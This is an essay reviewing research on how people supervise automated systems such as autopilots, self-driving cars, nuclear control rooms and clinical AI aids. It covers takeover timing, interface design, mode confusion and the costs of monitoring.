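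Fifteen people, one of them a pilot, tested the takeover on a laptop with a joystick. They had to keep a ball representing the aircraft's nose inside a moving circle. A simple autopilot flew first. After 50 seconds, the simulated aircraft abruptly became more sluggish. A sound signaled the participant to take over either immediately after this failure or 1.1 or 5.5 seconds later. The reserve-based trigger would fire at 1.1 seconds. The scores below are averages in scaled units. The last column gives the rise in tracking error from the ten seconds before the failure to the ten seconds after it.

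| Condition | Tracking error | Reserve | Rise in error at the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot alone | 478 | 8.92 | Not reported |
| Immediate alert | 354 | 6.80 | 82 |
| Alert based on reserve | 348 | 7.06 | 26 |
| Late alert | 383 | 6.84 | 216 |

The reserve-based takeover reduced tracking error by 27% compared with leaving the autopilot in control, but that autopilot had fixed settings and could not adapt to the failure, so it was a weak baseline. The difference between 348 and 354 was not significant. The smoother transition is better evidence for the trigger. Tracking error rose by 26, compared with 82 for an immediate alert.

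Working alone, the autopilot kept the largest reserve because it did not use the controls effectively enough to deal with the failure, so more reserve is not always better.

With a milder failure and only three participants, the reserve-based alert again gave the lowest tracking error, 217, compared with 236 for the immediate alert, 259 for the late one and 408 for the autopilot alone. The transitions were about equally rough with all three alerts.

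No one had to watch the reserve in these tests. The experimenters calculated the alert times beforehand, and the participants, who were expecting a failure, took about a second to respond. The results bear on when to alert someone who is ready to take over, but they are not evidence that a pilot would notice a falling reserve without an alert.

### Supervising without taking over

In the other arrangement, the pilot never takes the controls. The autopilot is *adaptive*, which means that it adjusts its own settings as the aircraft's behavior changes. It treats the last quarter of the actuator's travel as a buffer, and the pilot sets a number, μ, that determines how strongly it avoids that buffer. When its calculations call for a position *u* inside the buffer, it moves the actuator to:

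(*u* + μ × start of buffer) / (1 + μ)

For the 20-degree elevator, the buffer starts at 15 degrees. If the autopilot computes a deflection of 19 degrees, the elevator moves 17 degrees when μ is 1, 16 when μ is 3, and 15.2 when μ is 20. The autopilot also lowers its target for the aircraft's response, which Eraslan and colleagues call *graceful command degradation*. Otherwise it would treat the weaker response as an error and try to move the elevator further. The pilot sets μ to choose how far to relax the command in return for more reserve.

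Ten participants from the takeover experiment tried this arrangement with a simulated F-16 fighter. In training, they learned the best value of μ for each level of damage. In the test, the effectiveness of the controls fell to 20% and later to 15%. A sound and a colored line signaled each failure and its severity, and the participants used a lever to choose a value of μ from 1 to 20. The design also lets an alert pilot give the autopilot an estimate of the severity, but in this experiment the computer supplied a rough estimate.

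Altitude error rose by 0.0036 (in simulation units) after the first failure with the participants' settings and this estimate. It rose by 0.0051 when Eraslan and colleagues reran the flights without the estimate, and by 0.10, about 28 times the smallest increase, with μ fixed at 50 and no supervisor. The supervised autopilot also kept more in reserve.

Two other unsupervised autopilots performed even worse, but both already had much larger altitude errors before the first failure, so they are a poor basis for judging what supervision added. The autopilot with μ fixed at 50 is a fairer comparison because it started with the same error as the supervised one. But 50 was far outside the range available to the participants, and a fixed value inside that range might have done much better.

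It is also unclear how much human judgment contributed. The participants had learned which setting suited each level of damage, and the screen showed the level. A computer with the same information could perhaps have looked up the setting. Eraslan and colleagues note that the values for single failures stop working when one failure follows another, and a person's judgment might be more useful then.

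Eraslan and colleagues call their results a first step and want larger studies with more experienced pilots and realistic simulators. Earlier work on both designs used numerical simulations with a mathematical model of the pilot. Woods also cites Farjadian and colleagues (2021) as demonstrating capacity for maneuver on flight deck automation. These lines of evidence are not independent, because Woods and Annaswamy had worked with Farjadian on an early version of the idea in 2016.

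A more basic limitation is that in both experiments the controls failed but the sensors stayed accurate. The reserve measures how hard the autopilot is working, so it would look normal if a bad altimeter caused the autopilot to level off smoothly at the wrong altitude. A display of reserve could have warned the crew of the China Airlines 747 much earlier, but it would miss the sort of mismatch that most worries Dekker and Woods, at least until the autopilot began using large movements to act on the false reading.

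### Sharing the controls continuously

*Haptic shared control* avoids a handover. The person and the machine both apply force to the same steering wheel or joystick, so each can sense the other's intended movement. Eraslan and colleagues mention its use for keeping a car in its lane, steering around a curve and helping a drone operator avoid obstacles. The person can override the machine by pushing harder.

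If a lane-keeping system mistakes a line of road repairs for the edge of the lane, it might pull the wheel to the left with 3 newtons of force. The driver feels the pull, sees that the lane goes straight ahead, and holds the wheel with equal force to the right. The driver can correct this kind of error, which a measure of reserve would not detect, because the driver's eyes do not depend on the car's camera. The largest force the machine may apply is a direct measure of its authority. In one system that Eraslan and colleagues describe, this authority varies with how tightly the person grips the control. The developers tested that system with deliberately incorrect guidance.

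Haptic control provides much of the continuous feedback that Norman wanted. A pilot holding the wheel of the leaking airliner would probably have felt the wheel turn. But someone has to keep a hand on the control, and pilots use an autopilot partly to do other things. Eraslan and colleagues left haptic control out of their experiments because it had not been shown to help with severe failures.

### When the layers interfere with one another

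Most of these designs involve one machine and one supervisor. But many automated systems also depend on other automated systems, and often no one understands the whole arrangement. Woods describes the October 20, 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, as a benchmark failure of this kind. In such a failure, a breakdown in one layer causes further malfunctions and cuts off important services for many users who seem unconnected to it. He also lists outages at Microsoft's Azure and at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, within about a month.

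The AWS outage supports Woods's claim that failures can spread far beyond where they begin, to people who cannot supervise the system that failed. It is weaker support for adding layers, because Woods himself describes the infrastructure involved as "layered & tangled", so layers alone did not contain the failure. Layers that depend on one another may spread a failure instead of stopping it.

Critics of layered control can draw on the theory behind it. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) argue that highly evolved systems become complex mainly to be robust, but that this complexity can create new fragility. The evidence from aviation is more specific. According to Woods's summary, Rayo and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed eighteen incidents and accidents and found that automatic safeguards against the failure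 of other automation can themselves fail. A safeguard that misses a fault can delay the crew's diagnosis, and a false alert can lead them to do the wrong thing. Connections between systems can also turn an intended backup into a shared point of failure. The reanalysis cannot show how often such safeguards work, because a successful safeguard may leave no incident to study.

Even a simple safeguard involves a tradeoff. Suppose that each altimeter fails once in 10,000 flight hours, and that the autopilot disconnects whenever two altimeters disagree. It will rarely follow a false altitude, because both altimeters would have to be wrong in nearly the same way. But it will also disconnect when either one fails, so the crew will have to take over about once in 5,000 flight hours. A third altimeter would let the autopilot follow the two that agree. But if ice blocked two of them in the same way,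 the autopilot would follow those two and ignore the correct one.

Advocates of layered control can reply that the number of layers matters less than whether they fail for different reasons. An air traffic controller is a poor check on an aircraft's altimeter if the altitude on the controller's screen comes from that same altimeter. Near the ground, a radio altimeter is a better check because it measures height in a different way. People need the same scrutiny as machines, because a pilot can also be mistaken about the situation, and one who relies on the faulty altimeter will share the autopilot's error.

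The case for layered control is stronger when the extra layer is a person who can change what the automation is doing. Rayo and colleagues found that crews were central to resolving misbehavior by reconfiguring the automation. They also found that crews could have trouble telling which system had authority over what, and that people need new kinds of information when they monitor automation that monitors other automation. A layered architecture therefore increases the need for good displays.

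Designers can also contain some errors by limiting the autopilot's authority, for example by capping how far it may turn the wheel without the crew's approval. Such a cap requires no extra sensor and limits the damage from any kind of false reading, but it would also restrict the autopilot when the aircraft needed a large correction.

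## Whether a display can show enough

Unlike a cap on authority, a display of how hard the autopilot is working does not restrict the autopilot. It helps only if it shows what the crew needs to know and the crew takes it in. Engineers can check the first condition on paper, but checking the second requires experiments with people.

### A formal test of an interface

Degani and Heymann examine in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* whether a display gives a pilot enough information to do a particular task reliably. They note that logical statements make up more than 80% of the code in modern automatic flight control systems. A typical statement is "if the pilot presses this button in this mode, change to that mode." Engineers can therefore describe much of an autopilot as a *state machine*, a list of the states it can be in and the events that move it from one to another.

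The test compares the autopilot's state machine with a *user model*, which represents what the pilot expects from training and manuals. The analyst also needs to know which label the display shows in each state. The analyst starts the machine and the user model in matching states, applies the same events to both, and follows every possible sequence. In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani and Heymann combine the two into one model and look for *error states*, in which the user model no longer matches the machine, and *blocking states*, in which an event can occur in the machine but not in the user model.

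Suppose an autopilot is holding an aircraft level, with a target of 10,000 feet stored for the next climb. If the pilot presses CLIMB, the aircraft climbs to 10,000 feet and levels off. But after ten minutes in level flight, the autopilot discards the target, and pressing CLIMB then makes the aircraft climb until someone stops it. The display reads HOLD both before and after the autopilot discards the target, and nobody has told the pilot about the ten-minute rule.

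| Event | Machine | Label | Pilot expects | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Level, target stored | HOLD | Level | Yes |
| Pilot presses CLIMB at once | Climbing, will level off | CLIMB | Climbing, will level off | Yes |
| Ten minutes pass instead | Level, no target | HOLD | Level | Yes |
| Pilot then presses CLIMB | Climbing, will not level off | CLIMB | Climbing, will level off | No |

After ten minutes, the pilot still correctly believes that the aircraft is level. The mismatch appears only when the pilot next presses the button, so the analyst has to follow sequences of events. This machine has four states and the user model has two, so there are at most eight combinations to check. A real autopilot has far more, but a computer can search for combinations that nobody would think to try in a simulator. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton,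 Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews methods of this kind.

Adding a second label, HOLD NO TARGET, is purely an interface change, and it fixes the problem if the pilot also learns what the label means. A pilot who hadn't learned this would still expect the aircraft to level off. A pilot who knew the rule but had no label would know that two outcomes were possible but couldn't tell which to expect.

Degani and Heymann found a similar defect in a real autopilot. In their example, an aircraft is climbing to 9,000 feet and the autopilot switches to Capture mode at 7,000. At 8,500 feet, a controller tells the crew to descend. If the crew selects 8,000 feet, the autopilot descends to it, but if they select 6,000, it abandons the capture and keeps climbing indefinitely. The response depends on whether the new altitude is above or below the one at which Capture began. This starting altitude varies from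 climb to climb, and the display never shows it. Neither the manual nor the training covered the rule.

One crew described the result to NASA's voluntary reporting system. They were passing 26,500 feet on the way to 27,000 when a controller cleared them to descend to 24,000. The first officer selected the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet. At that rate, climbing the extra 2,000 feet would have taken more than six minutes.

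Telling pilots the rule would not be enough, because they would also have to read the altitude at the moment the mode changed. Degani and Heymann suggest displaying that altitude, which leaves the pilot to make the comparison, or displaying directly whether the aircraft will level off. They mention redesigning the autopilot but leave it outside the scope of their paper. If the autopilot responded the same way every time, pilots would not have to learn the rule or watch the extra indication, so a redesign may be better even where a display would be enough.

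In *Formal analysis and automatic generation of user interfaces*, Heymann and Degani (2007) extended the approach from checking interfaces to generating them. Their first criterion is that the interface must be correct, judged by its indications together with manuals and training.

### Information the machine does not have

The autopilot that abandoned its capture had the missing altitude in its software. If the altimeter is faulty, though, the information the pilot needs may not be anywhere in the machine. Suppose the hypothetical autopilot now always keeps its 10,000-foot target, but its only altimeter may be reading 1,000 feet too high.

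| | Altimeter correct | Altimeter 1,000 feet too high |
|---|---|---|
| True altitude | 6,000 feet | 5,000 feet |
| Altimeter reading | 6,000 feet | 6,000 feet |
| Label | HOLD, TARGET 10,000 | HOLD, TARGET 10,000 |
| Where the aircraft levels off after CLIMB | 10,000 feet | 9,000 feet |

The same button again leads to two different outcomes, but a second label cannot cure the problem, because the autopilot has no basis for choosing between the labels. Everything on the display depends on the readings the machine has received and the data already stored in it:

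display = *D*(readings, stored data)

Here *D* is whatever rule the designer chooses. If two situations produce the same readings and the stored data are the same, every possible *D* gives the same display in both. The designer can enlarge the altitude readout, change its color or add a voice, but the pilot will still see or hear the same thing in both situations.

A satellite receiver would distinguish the two cases, because it would give a height of about 6,000 feet in the first and 5,000 in the second. The autopilot could then warn that the receiver and the altimeter disagree. The comparison needs some tolerance, because altimeters work from air pressure, and unusually warm or cold air can make their readings differ from the satellite height by a few hundred feet even when both instruments are working. With a tolerance of 500 feet, the warning would catch the thousand-foot error but miss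 an error of 300 feet. It also would not show which instrument was wrong.

The other source could be a stored limit on the aircraft's performance rather than a new sensor. If the altimeter reading jumped by 1,000 feet in one second, that would mean climbing at 60,000 feet a minute, which no airliner can do, so the autopilot could reject the reading. The same check would miss an altimeter that drifted slowly.

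Ecological displays use physical relations in much the same way, but let the operator make the comparison. They still depend on having enough measurements. The display of the leaking water tank worked because the tank had meters on both the inflow and the outflow. Without the outflow meter, a steady level and an inflow of 12 liters a minute would show only that:

outflow + leak = 12

The tank might be delivering 10 liters a minute and losing 2, or delivering 12 and losing none. Drawing the inflow more clearly would not help the operator tell which is happening.

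A machine usually also has to compute how near it is to a limit. The vertical navigation mode on some airliners follows a descent path that it calculates partly from a wind forecast. *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, a survey paper that also reviews earlier research, explains that when the tailwind is stronger than forecast, the system lets the aircraft speed up within limits to stay near the path. If the aircraft still cannot stay within 150 feet of the path, the system switches to a mode that controls speed and stops following the path. The existing message telling the crew to add drag appears only after the problem has begun.

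An earlier warning would need a small calculation. If the aircraft is 90 feet above the path and the gap is growing by 20 feet a minute, the switch is three minutes away. The system already has both numbers, but someone has to program it to combine them. Other limits are harder to calculate. In the example based on Eraslan and colleagues' work, a damaged elevator may have 3.3 degrees of travel left. Whether that is enough depends on how much effect each degree still has, which the machine must estimate from the aircraft's response.

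### Whether this defeats the interface view

These examples show that a better display is not always enough if the machine stays the same. Advocates of better interfaces may not need to claim otherwise. Mumaw includes data validity in his list of what an interface must convey, so he can reply that a second source of altitude is part of building a good interface. But by the test used so far, adding a second source is an architecture change.

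Critics could fairly object that this reply stretches the word "interface" to cover any sensor or computation, which makes the interface view impossible to refute. The reply still has some practical substance, because a designer could send the result of a satellite comparison only to the crew and leave the autopilot's control software unchanged. This design would keep much of the engineering advantage of a supplementary display, although it would need more equipment and testing than a new label.

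The advantage disappears if the comparison can also disconnect the autopilot or change which altitude it follows. Engineers then have to examine how a false comparison would affect the flight. For someone deciding what to build, whether the result is only shown to people or also controls the aircraft may matter more than whether the change involves new computation.

Pilots also have information that the machine lacks. In Norman's leaking airliner, the second officer confirmed the leak by looking out of the window. A display can show which altimeter reading the autopilot is using, but it cannot establish that the reading is wrong without another source. A pilot who can see the ground, or who has just heard a different altitude from a controller with independent information, may then notice the conflict. Because a pilot can supply the second source, the original interface view has some support,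 but this check works only when the pilot has independent information and looks at the reading.

### What pilots notice

The user in Degani and Heymann's test reads every label and remembers every rule, but real pilots do neither. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied *mode awareness*, which they defined in 1994 as a supervisor's ability to monitor and anticipate the behavior of an automated system. This standard is demanding because a pilot can read the current mode correctly and still not know what the system will do next.

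In simulations of whole flights, Woods and Sarter saw crews make errors that they linked to the design of the automation and to the crews' training. They report that similar breakdowns occasionally occur on ordinary flights, usually without serious consequences, though a few contribute to near misses or accidents. The simulator studies therefore provide good evidence that mode problems exist and some evidence about their causes, but they do not establish how often these problems endanger a flight.

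Woods and Sarter also explain why a display that works on a quiet flight may fail on a difficult one. Under their *escalation principle*, people need to gather more information and communicate more as a situation gets worse. If reading the automation's status takes effort, that effort increases just when the crew has the least attention to spare. Even if the display shows all the necessary data, the crew must still find and combine them in time. After an accident, reviewers may point out that the data were available and ask why nobody put them together.

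In a 2001 eye-tracking study cited in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens found that crews typically looked at the mode labels less than 5% of the time. The crews were not necessarily careless. The paper also cites Polson and Javaux, who argued that when pilots select a mode, other displays and the aircraft's behavior usually confirm that it has engaged. Pilots learn to rely on this pattern, which is efficient when they have just selected a mode. It offers less protection when the mode changes by itself, because they have no reason to look for confirmation.

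In the paper's own survey, from June 2021, 145 volunteer airline pilots reported an average of about two mode confusions in the previous year (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 2.4). A third reported none. For a pilot who makes 300 flights a year, two confusions would mean one every 150 flights.

Of the pilots surveyed, 89% said the most confusing modes were those that control the vertical path and speed together. Most of them flew the Boeing 737, so their answers may partly reflect that family of aircraft. Less experienced pilots reported more confusion. Forty pilots mentioned having to correct the vertical path as a result, and twelve mentioned having to abandon an approach.

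When pilots were asked how they discovered the confusion, 81% said they noticed it themselves, 17% said the other pilot did, and only 1% credited an alert. Crews evidently correct most of these problems without help, but the cockpit does little to draw attention to them. The survey also leaves out confusion that nobody noticed, so the true number could be higher.

*Automation surprise* reports a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots about a broader category, automation surprises. The average was about three a year per pilot. Fewer than 10% of the surprises reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. Surprises were more common with more complex modes, among pilots with less flying experience, and on duty periods longer than eight hours. The researchers attributed the surprises to complexity in the system and its interface rather than to errors in the pilots' thinking.

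This conclusion fits both a better display and a simpler autopilot. The Brazilian pilots were less interested in either. Only 14% of the measures they chose involved better equipment, and the rest involved human performance. About 35% of the pilots thought that monitoring the mode labels and calling out changes was the best protection. Their support for closer monitoring is weak evidence that the labels are good enough, although pilots may know best what helps them in the existing cockpit.

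### Displays that make automation visible

Researchers often call a display *transparent* if it reveals how automation works. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) warn that the word has nearly opposite meanings in different fields. In human factors, it usually means that people can see into the automation, while in computer networking it can mean that people do not notice the technology. An autopilot that quietly holds a leaking aircraft level would be transparent in the networking sense but not in the human factors one.

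Some of the most realistic evidence comes from nuclear control rooms. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-plant nuclear simulator. In the first two, transparent displays showed what the automation in individual parts of the plant was doing. This automation included controllers, protective functions and interlocks, which prevent equipment from operating in unsafe conditions. Crews performed better with the transparent displays.

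In the third experiment, a more agent-like system carried out plant procedures by itself while separate displays showed what it was doing, and this time the benefits did not appear. The experiment changed both the kind of automation and the way the crew saw it, so it is unclear which change mattered. One possible explanation is that an operator can quickly understand why an interlock is holding a valve shut, while following a long procedure takes continual attention. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude only that designers should be cautious about extending the principle to automation that acts as an agent.

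The military has also studied transparent displays for computer agents. US defense researchers developed a model called Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency, or SAT, to guide the design of displays that help people work with intelligent agents. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed attempts to validate it and found a mixed record:

| Outcome | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| Task performance | Sometimes improved as predicted, sometimes did not |
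| Workload | Mostly weak and not statistically significant; one study found large effects on some measures of workload |
| Trust | Sometimes a convincing effect, sometimes an effect in only part of the data |
| Awareness of the situation | Some small effects, with other predictions unsupported; one study found no effect |

For the awareness results, Skraaning and colleagues describe the effects as small but report values of 0.6 to 0.7 for η², the share of the variation that the displays explain. Those values would indicate very large effects, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. They also found that researchers had interpreted the model differently. The same kind of information was assigned to different levels of transparency in different displays, and sometimes within a single design. A null result could therefore mean that the model is wrong or that the experimenters did not build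 the display it calls for.

A broader review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, is somewhat more favorable. It covers 17 controlled experiments in which people responded to an agent's proposals, supervised agents or only monitored them. Overall, the results pointed toward a benefit, but the effects on awareness, workload and performance varied with the task, the type of agent and how closely designers integrated the extra information with the main display. Differences in integration could help explain the control-room results, since the successful and unsuccessful designs also presented their information differently.

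Designers can also provide the information outside the display. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) asked people to avoid collisions in a simplified simulation of ships at sea, with help from an imperfect decision aid. In their first experiment, participants who learned from the instructions which features of the situation the aid used followed its advice more and performed better. In Degani and Heymann's terms, the instructions improved the user model. But following the aid more helps only when it is right often enough, so the benefit might not carry over to a less reliable aid.

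The evidence for ecological displays has a similar weakness. Laboratory studies in many fields have found that these displays improve performance, but the nuclear industry, where much of the early work took place, has been slow to adopt them. The studies support the claim that a well-designed display can help people solve unfamiliar problems, though they are less informative about control rooms where operators use the same display for years and serious faults are rare.

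### When people see the evidence and follow the machine

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), an AI Frontiers article by Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods, describes a hospital monitoring experiment in which people had both the machine's conclusion and the data they needed to question it. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. A good rating was high for patients heading for an emergency and low for the others.

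In a study described in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), every case shown to participants included a display of the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Some cases came with no AI assistance. In others, an AI system gave the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, marked the data relevant to the patient's condition, or did both.

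Participants did 53% to 67% better than they did without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Adding the annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone also helped in some cases and harmed in others, but the effect was weaker.

A decline of more than 100% is possible because the researchers measured how well participants separated emergencies from other cases. Suppose that without AI, participants rate their concern at 7 for emergencies and 3 for other patients, a difference of 4 points. A 60% improvement widens the difference to 6.4. A 100% decline reduces it to zero, so the ratings no longer distinguish the two groups. A 120% decline makes it −0.8, meaning participants are more worried about safe patients than about emergencies.

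Participants had the same patient data whether or not they saw the AI's predictions. Without AI, participants easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm got wrong, but they consistently misjudged the same kind of case when a misleading prediction appeared beside the data. Further analysis suggests that participants did not reliably recognize when the predictions were wrong. The researchers also concluded that participants had not become lazy or consciously left the decision to the AI.

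This is evidence against expecting an explanation to protect people from a bad recommendation, but it is weaker evidence against the interface view as a whole. Ohio State University reports that the prediction appeared as a solid red bar and that Rayo thought it had overwhelmed the annotations. An advocate of better interfaces could reasonably call this a badly balanced display. A less prominent prediction might have done less harm, though it might also have helped less when it was right.

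The study is a limited guide to hospital care because most participants were students, and they rated past cases instead of treating patients. The largest gains and losses came from the best and worst predictions, so they do not show the system's average effect. As a rough illustration, suppose every correct prediction improved performance by 60% and every wrong one reduced it by 108%, the midpoints of the two ranges. The average effect would be positive as long as fewer than about 36% of the predictions were wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods would object to relying on the average alone, because it can hide a few missed emergencies that matter more than many small improvements.

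More recent research on skin conditions found that an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. DHInsights, a digital health publication, reports that explanations from a language model raised the accuracy of people without clinical training by 13.4% when the AI diagnosis was right, but lowered it by 21.1% when the diagnosis was wrong, the largest decline of any form of assistance. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, apparently describing the same study, reports that clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice and performed best when they saw the prediction without an explanation.

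People also relied on the AI more if they saw the explanation before forming their own view. The researchers suggested making users commit to an initial diagnosis before they see the AI's output. This would change only the interface, because the AI would produce the same diagnosis and users would just see it later. But it would take extra time, so it suits a doctor examining a photograph better than a pilot who has 30 seconds to avoid another aircraft.

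The first design principle on a preliminary list from Morey, Rayo and Woods's laboratory is that a machine should show people how it is misaligned with the world, even when it cannot detect the misalignment itself. That seems impossible to do literally, but an autopilot with one altimeter can at least show the reading it is using. The nurses' experiment suggests that the designer must then avoid displaying the machine's conclusion so prominently that people overlook the reading. A large green ON TARGET light beside the altitude could affect a pilot much as the red bar affected the nurses.

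## Whether a supervisor can take over in time

Suppose the pilot notices that the altimeter is wrong, perhaps because the ground looks too close. The pilot still has to work out what happened, take control and climb, and the aircraft needs a few seconds to respond. Even a perfect warning doesn't help if it leaves too little time for these steps.

### The time condition

A supervisor can prevent harm only if four steps fit into the time available:

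notice + understand + act + recover < time available

The time available runs from when the machine starts to go wrong to when harm occurs. Recovery counts toward the time needed because a vehicle or plant keeps moving toward harm for a while after someone acts. Harm therefore becomes unavoidable some time before it happens, and the supervisor has to finish the first three steps by then.

For example, a car driving itself at 30 meters a second (about 67 miles an hour) sounds an alarm when it is 150 meters from a truck stopped in its lane. At that speed, it would reach the truck in 5 seconds. Braking at 6 meters per second squared, the car needs 75 meters to stop. That leaves the driver 75 meters, or 2.5 seconds, to notice the alarm, understand it and start braking. This assumes the driver doesn't swerve.

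*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides realistic times for these three steps. It combines 129 studies and defines takeover time as the interval between an alert, or a critical event on the road, and the driver's intervention, usually by braking or steering. Its statistical model gives an average of 2.15 seconds in an urgent situation when the alert includes a sound and the driver is looking at something that is not handheld. The model also estimates how that average changes with the alert and what the driver is doing. The table applies these estimates to the truck.

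| Situation | Takeover time | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds, driver reading a mounted screen | 2.15 s | 140 m | Stops 10 m short |
| Same, but the alert makes no sound | 2.66 s | 155 m | Hits the truck at 27 km/h |
| Alarm sounds and something vibrates | 1.80 s | 129 m | Stops 21 m short |
| Alarm sounds, driver holding a phone | 2.71 s | 156 m | Hits the truck at 31 km/h |
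| Driver holding a phone, alarm at 200 m | 2.71 s | 156 m | Stops 44 m short |
| Driver holding a phone, car limited to 25 m/s | 2.71 s | 120 m | Stops 30 m short |

A display or an alarm can shorten the first two steps. Adding a sound saves half a second, which is enough to prevent this collision. But an alarm can't shorten the 75 meters of braking, and it can do little about the time a driver needs to put down a phone and reach for the wheel. The last two rows are architecture changes, which affect the right-hand side of the condition. A sensor that detects the truck 50 meters earlier gives the driver another 1.7 seconds, over three times what the sound saves. Limiting the car's speed gives the driver more time and shortens the braking distance.

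Limited authority matters most when the machine creates the danger. Suppose the same car mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and steers away from it, with 0.85 meters of room on each side of its lane. If the system can accelerate the car sideways at 3 meters per second squared, the car leaves the lane in 0.75 seconds, and few drivers could respond that fast. If the designers cap the sideways acceleration at 0.3 meters per second squared, the car takes 2.4 seconds to leave the lane, and a driver who responds in 2.15 seconds and steers back firmly will just stay inside it. But with that cap, the car could not follow any flat bend with a radius under 3 kilometers at this speed, while the higher limit allowed bends as tight as 300 meters.

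### Bainbridge's ironies

The time a person needs to take over also depends on how automation has changed their job. In *Ironies of Automation*, written as computer control was spreading through process plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating most of a task can make the rest harder. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators the remaining tasks. The operators then have to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but automation has taken away the practice they need to do this well.

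Operators become worse at acting and recovering because their manual skill fades. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing above and below the target. Bainbridge notes that someone who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become inexperienced again. If the output starts to swing after a takeover, that person can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their correction was clumsy. Yet an operator usually takes over because something is already wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

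Operators' understanding of the plant suffers too, partly because people forget knowledge they rarely use. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing, and they build that knowledge gradually as they control it. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly takes over from a machine has no time for this preparation. A good display can help them understand the situation faster, but they still need time to read it and think.

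The first step in taking over, noticing the problem, may be the weakest. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a plant installed a computer because it can weigh more factors than operators can, and faster, the operators may also be unable to judge whether its decisions are right.

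She thought operators could still shut down a process by hand if they could safely leave it alone for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For somewhat faster failures, they might gain time with responses they had practiced until they needed no thought, which requires frequent sessions on a realistic simulator. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

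Whether a supervisor can take over in time is a better guide than a general preference for or against human control, because the answer depends on how fast the process fails. Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's research and does not measure how much slower an out-of-practice operator is. In driving research, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over about one second faster on their second takeover in an experiment. Practice may explain some of that difference, but some probably comes from expecting another takeover.

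Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, a literature review, reports that a similar measure, scheduled periods of manual driving, kept drivers more alert and shortened the time they took to resume steering. This remedy changes the division of work and requires people to give up some of the convenience of automation.

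### What monitoring costs

Operators often remain legally responsible for a machine even when they have little chance of correcting it. In the 2024 exchange on automation failure, the aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett complained that people justify automation as a way to eliminate human error and then, when it fails, blame the person who did not disconnect it soon enough. Anyone who attributes such failures to complacency assumes that a more attentive person would have succeeded.

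Pritchett proposed asking two questions before making that assumption. Could a person tell that the automation is failing to meet the demands of the situation, given the information available at the time and what they know about how the machine uses it? And could they then take control and recover, given a reasonable reaction time and the speed at which the system responds? If the answer to either question is no, making someone responsible does not make the system safe. In the truck example, the answer to the second question is no when the driver is holding a phone, although a rule against phones could change that. For the car that swerves within 0.75 seconds, the answer is no for almost any driver.

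These tests also determine how often a supervisor has to check the machine. Suppose a robot's mistake causes damage after 60 seconds, and the supervisor needs 20 seconds to take over and recover. The supervisor has to finish a check at least every 40 seconds, because the mistake might begin just after the previous check. If each check takes 10 seconds, monitoring uses a quarter of the supervisor's time. If the damage comes after 30 seconds instead, the supervisor has to finish a check every 10 seconds and can do nothing else.

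Checking a machine's work can take more time than the machine saves. Pritchett cites research by IJtsma (2019) on spacewalks, which found that using robots could take astronauts more time than doing the work themselves, because they had to check what the robots had done. A person may have to confirm that the robot has finished one task correctly before ordering the next, so each may spend time waiting for the other. Robots may still save time, but a designer who counts only the tasks they take over will overestimate the benefit.

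The workload of monitoring also depends on what the supervisor checks. A supervisor who checks only the result of a machine's work needs enough expertise to recognize a bad result. Checking the input data, the calculation and the output commands as well means doing much of the work a second time. Pritchett and her students found little research describing how people monitor, which makes it hard to estimate the workload in advance.

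Checking more often doesn't always help, because a check can come at the wrong time or lack context. Pritchett describes unfinished research by Fickett on small electric aircraft. Checking the battery while it is still charging may raise a false alarm about a flight that will have enough power by takeoff. A final check avoids this but may delay the flight. Even then, the battery level alone doesn't show whether the charge is sufficient, since that also depends on payload, wind and the battery's condition.

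Like Klein and colleagues, Pritchett wants a machine to warn its supervisor when the machine may soon need help. Such warnings would let the supervisor check less often. She would also like machines to detect when conditions violate the assumptions their designers made. A supervisor who checked less often would have to be confident that the machine could detect such violations.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

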